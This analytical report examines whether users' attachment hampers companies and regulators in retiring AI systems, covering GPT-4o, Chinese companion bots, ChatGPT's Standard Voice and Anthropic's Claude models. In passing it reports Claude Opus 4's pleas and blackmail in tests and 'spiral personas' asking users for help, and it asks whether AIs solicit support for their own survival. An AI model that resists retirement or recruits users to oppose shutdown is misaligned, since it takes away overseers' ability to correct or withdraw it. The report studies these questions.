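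*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025. Naito classed 78 per cent of the Japanese posts as showing attachment, compared with 38 per cent of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. A company that withdraws a model worldwide on the same day may therefore face much more resistance in one country than in another.

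Naito argues that attachment makes models harder to discontinue. Providers may keep old models longer than makes technical sense, including models with known safety faults, because they fear a backlash. In Naito's view, this shortens the time in which companies and regulators can still change a system's behaviour.

The first part of this argument fits what happened next, since OpenAI gave in the day after Naito stopped collecting posts. But the study used a small sample of 150 posts, and it measured what people wrote in 48 hours, not how much their reaction harmed OpenAI. OpenAI's later success also suggests that it wasn't too late to act in this case. Naito recommended gradual changes and a short period in which users could choose either model, and GPT-4o's unplanned, temporary return worked in much the same way.

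### The campaign for the weights

The main petition to keep GPT-4o began in April 2025, before OpenAI first withdrew the model. It passed 20,000 signatures after OpenAI announced the model's retirement in January 2026. Some users posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions, and others flooded the comments on Altman's livestreams. OpenAI didn't change its plan. On 28 February, two weeks after the retirement, just over 30 people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside its San Francisco headquarters.

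By 11 October 2026 the petition had 23,930 signatures, which is a lot for a discontinued product but very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. According to 量子位, the campaign has succeeded only once, when OpenAI restored the model in August 2025.

Some supporters now ask for the weights instead. The February petition called on OpenAI to release them under a licence for non-commercial research. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that would let anyone run, change or sell the model. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and acting autonomously. If OpenAI wouldn't release the weights, the coalition asked it to at least promise not to delete the model. On 7 October, a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that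 OpenAI release only the finished model and keep its data and training methods secret. OpenAI has not responded to these requests.

Releasing GPT-4o's weights would take away far more of OpenAI's control than restoring the model to ChatGPT did. OpenAI was able to retire the restored model six months later, but it could never recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded. 量子位 describes the campaigners as asking for less and less, which is true of the cost to OpenAI, because the company would no longer have to run the model.

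The coalition's safety argument also leaves out emotional dependence, which none of the three ratings covers. The version the coalition wants may flatter users, too. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that also flattered them.

The wider movement shows little sign of sharing this aim. The February petition for the weights had only 472 signatures by October, about one for every 50 on the main petition. Most supporters may just want GPT-4o to be available in ChatGPT.

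Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. Some users who built their own versions could in principle rely on this access, but OpenAI is ending it too. *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (Digital Matters, 2026) listed the original May 2024 version and versions that customers had trained further. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) later reported that the shutdown had gone ahead. The remaining versions are due to be shut down on 14 January 2027, according to *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026), 17 months after OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT.

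### Companions closed in China

When China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three major Chinese AI platforms, had announced they were suspending their agent features. Users had made companions with these features by choosing each one's personality, voice and relationship to them.

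The platforms seem to have done more than the rules required. The rules forbid virtual partners and relatives for minors. They also require separate modes for minors and adults, according to Zhang (2026) in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*. A company could have kept companions for adults and watched for signs of dependence, but closing the feature for everyone may have been cheaper and less risky.

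The Chinese feature *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (冷杉RECORD, 2026) draws on interviews with more than ten users. Xiaojing, a graduate student, had talked to the same companion for 673 days before learning of the closure on 3 July. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant, was chatting with her companion about dinner when she learned from a message that it no longer existed.

Users filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer websites, and some sued. They gave the platforms' replacement apps bad reviews. One man posted a receipt for half a kilogram of cow dung he had ordered to a platform founder's address. By mid-August the platforms had not replied publicly or restored the companions.

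These users had less power than GPT-4o's supporters did in August 2025. OpenAI had made its own decision and could reverse it at little risk, but a Chinese platform that backed down might have had to answer to the government. The major platforms also acted at about the same time, so a disappointed user couldn't punish one by moving to another. Sceptics who trust human control can cite this as a case where the state overcame both users' attachment and competition between companies.

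Some users kept their companions after the service closed by recreating them elsewhere. A user called Yezi, who had modelled hers on a former boyfriend, paid to export 35,000 messages, condensed them into a few thousand words of memories and moved the character to another role-playing system within days. The copy had lost its sense of time and no longer seemed to have a life of its own, but she was happy to have it back. Three days before the closure, Xue Hanlin, a Peking University researcher, released a free tool for exporting conversations. More than 200 people saved the instructions, and dozens reported that their companions were working again.

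Other attempts failed. Xiaojing couldn't export her conversations because somebody else had created the character, and the version she rebuilt by hand made little sense. Some users didn't try, because they felt a copy would not be the same companion.

The new rules may make such moves easier because they give users the right to copy their chat histories. This protects people's data, but they can also use the copies to rebuild a companion elsewhere. A regulator can make a large platform close a feature overnight, but would find it much harder to inspect software on thousands of home computers. Still, 200 saved tutorials don't prove that many people escaped the closures, and a private copy reaches far fewer people than Doubao or Qwen.

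### Two attempts to retire a voice

OpenAI has also tried twice to retire Standard Voice, the older of ChatGPT's two spoken modes in 2025. Standard Voice used three models in sequence, the first to recognise speech and the last to produce it, which made it slower than its successor, Advanced Voice. Some users still preferred its pacing and more detailed answers.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it would remove ChatGPT's Standard Voice on 9 September, but it dropped the plan after users complained (TechRadar, *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*, 2025). On 10 November 2026, it announced that it would remove both Standard and Advanced Voice on 11 December. OpenAI said nearly everyone who used voice in ChatGPT had moved to its newer voice model, GPT-Live (McNeal, *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, 2026).

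TechRadar's *I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me* called the opponents "small but vocal". The founder of a Reddit group with more than 1,100 members started a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people use features such as voice and dictation in ChatGPT, so the group amounts to fewer than one in 100,000 of them. On 30 November, 日本時事新聞's *ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了* (2026) still gave 11 December as the end date, so the second protest has not worked so far.

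The petition's organiser asks supporters not to describe ChatGPT as a partner or their only companion, and not to say they can't cope without a particular voice, warning that such messages could turn the discussion towards AI safety. The organiser wants them to write about accessibility, their work and the business they might take elsewhere. Some Chinese users took a similar approach, insisting that they were not emotionally dependent on their companions and were defending their digital intellectual property.

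Lai's figures on work suggest that many of these practical reasons may be sincere. But once campaigners know that talk of love weakens their case, their public protests become a poor guide to how many of them are attached. A company or regulator that looked only at the stated reasons could mistake an attachment problem for a dispute about product features.

### Preserving retired Claude models

Anthropic's model retirements have also upset people. Platformer reported that about 200 people attended a funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse on 2 August 2025, after the company had shut off access to models in that family. One speaker said that perhaps everything about them was "downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet".

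Three months later, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly or used heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Paying users can still talk to Claude Opus 3, although Anthropic officially retired it in January 2026. After the model said in its retirement interview that it would like to keep writing, Anthropic gave it a blog.

Users' affection was one of several reasons for the promise. Anthropic mentioned users who value a particular model's character, researchers who might want to study old models, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. It also cited safety: after Claude Opus 4's pleas and blackmail in tests, it hoped that models would have less reason to resist a retirement that wasn't final. The funeral came before the promise, but that doesn't show that it influenced the decision.

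A developer that preserves a model's weights gives up little control. Anthropic still decides who can use an old model, and can restrict it or switch it off. It has given up only permanent deletion, which would matter if someone stole the weights or if later managers wanted to bring back a dangerous model. Claude Opus 3 is only partly retired, since paying users can still use it. This goes further than preserving its weights, because the model keeps gaining admirers and people can publish their new conversations with it.

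A promise to preserve weights could make it easier to withdraw a model. The GPT-4o coalition's fallback request included asking OpenAI not to delete the model, and a company that had already agreed to this would have one less demand to argue about. But the promise would not satisfy users who want to keep talking to their companion now.

### What a larger following could change

In each case, a company could still withdraw the system when it decided to, although the price and the result varied.

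| System | Who decided | Delay | Known costs | What users kept or rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Six months | Protests, cancelled subscriptions and running the old model for longer | Home-made versions |
| Chinese companions | The platforms, under new state rules | None after the rules took effect | Nearly 1,000 complaints and some lawsuits | Companions rebuilt from exported chats |
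| Standard Voice | OpenAI | 15 months, if it goes on 11 December | Protests and running an extra voice mode | Old conversations, which GPT-Live can continue |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | Still open to paying users | Running the model and storing its weights | Access on Anthropic's terms |

None of the companies has published what these delays cost. A hypothetical example shows how the share of attached users can decide whether retiring a model saves money. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay a company $20 a month, and running an old model costs $5 million a month. If 0.1 per cent of subscribers are attached to the model and half of them would cancel, retiring it loses the company $200,000 a month, far less than it saves. If 5 per cent are attached, the company loses $10 million a month, and keeping the model is cheaper. The lost revenue equals the saving when 2.5 per cent are attached.

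Surveys suggest that perhaps a few per cent of adults are strongly attached to an AI system, which is close to that threshold. But they are attached to many different systems, and some would stay with the company after losing one. However, attached users may be most of the customers of a business that sells only AI companions, so it might never retire a popular character unless a government forced it to. In a democracy, enough attached voters could also make the government hesitate to do that.

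The table is also biased because it includes only systems that somebody tried to withdraw. If a company keeps a model because it fears a protest, as Naito expects some to do, there is no announcement or reversal for journalists to report. The cases could therefore make human control look stronger than it is.

Open weights would change the result even with few attached users, because none of the steps OpenAI took against GPT-4o would have affected a copy on someone else's computer. The Chinese users who moved their companions show that people will go to some trouble to keep a companion, even when the copy is worse. With the original weights, the copy could behave just like the lost companion.

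### Whether any AI asked for the support

No published evidence shows that GPT-4o organised the campaign to save it, or that the Chinese companions asked users to complain. In both cases, people became attached to an AI system and acted when they lost it, much as the residents who used the telephone assistant did. These withdrawals are therefore better evidence for the power of attachment than of solicitation.

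But the evidence consists mainly of public posts and interviews. Lai studied people's posts on X, not their private conversations with GPT-4o. The spiral personas that appeared earlier in 2025 asked for help, and nearly all involved GPT-4o, so some campaigners could have received similar requests.

AI has written some of the appeals. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Advanced voice versus standard voice*, a user said they had got ChatGPT to write a plea explaining why losing Standard Voice would cut "a lifeline" for many people. The user chose the aim and asked for the text, so this was not strategic solicitation by the AI. But using AI this way makes protesting easier, and a reader who saw only the plea couldn't tell whose idea it was.

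Claude Opus 3's blog comes closer to deliberate solicitation, because the model expressed a wish about its own future and Anthropic granted it. But the model was answering Anthropic's question, and nothing suggests that it was trying to win supporters. Claude Opus 4's pleas in fictional tests may have had a larger effect, because they helped persuade Anthropic to change how it retires real models.
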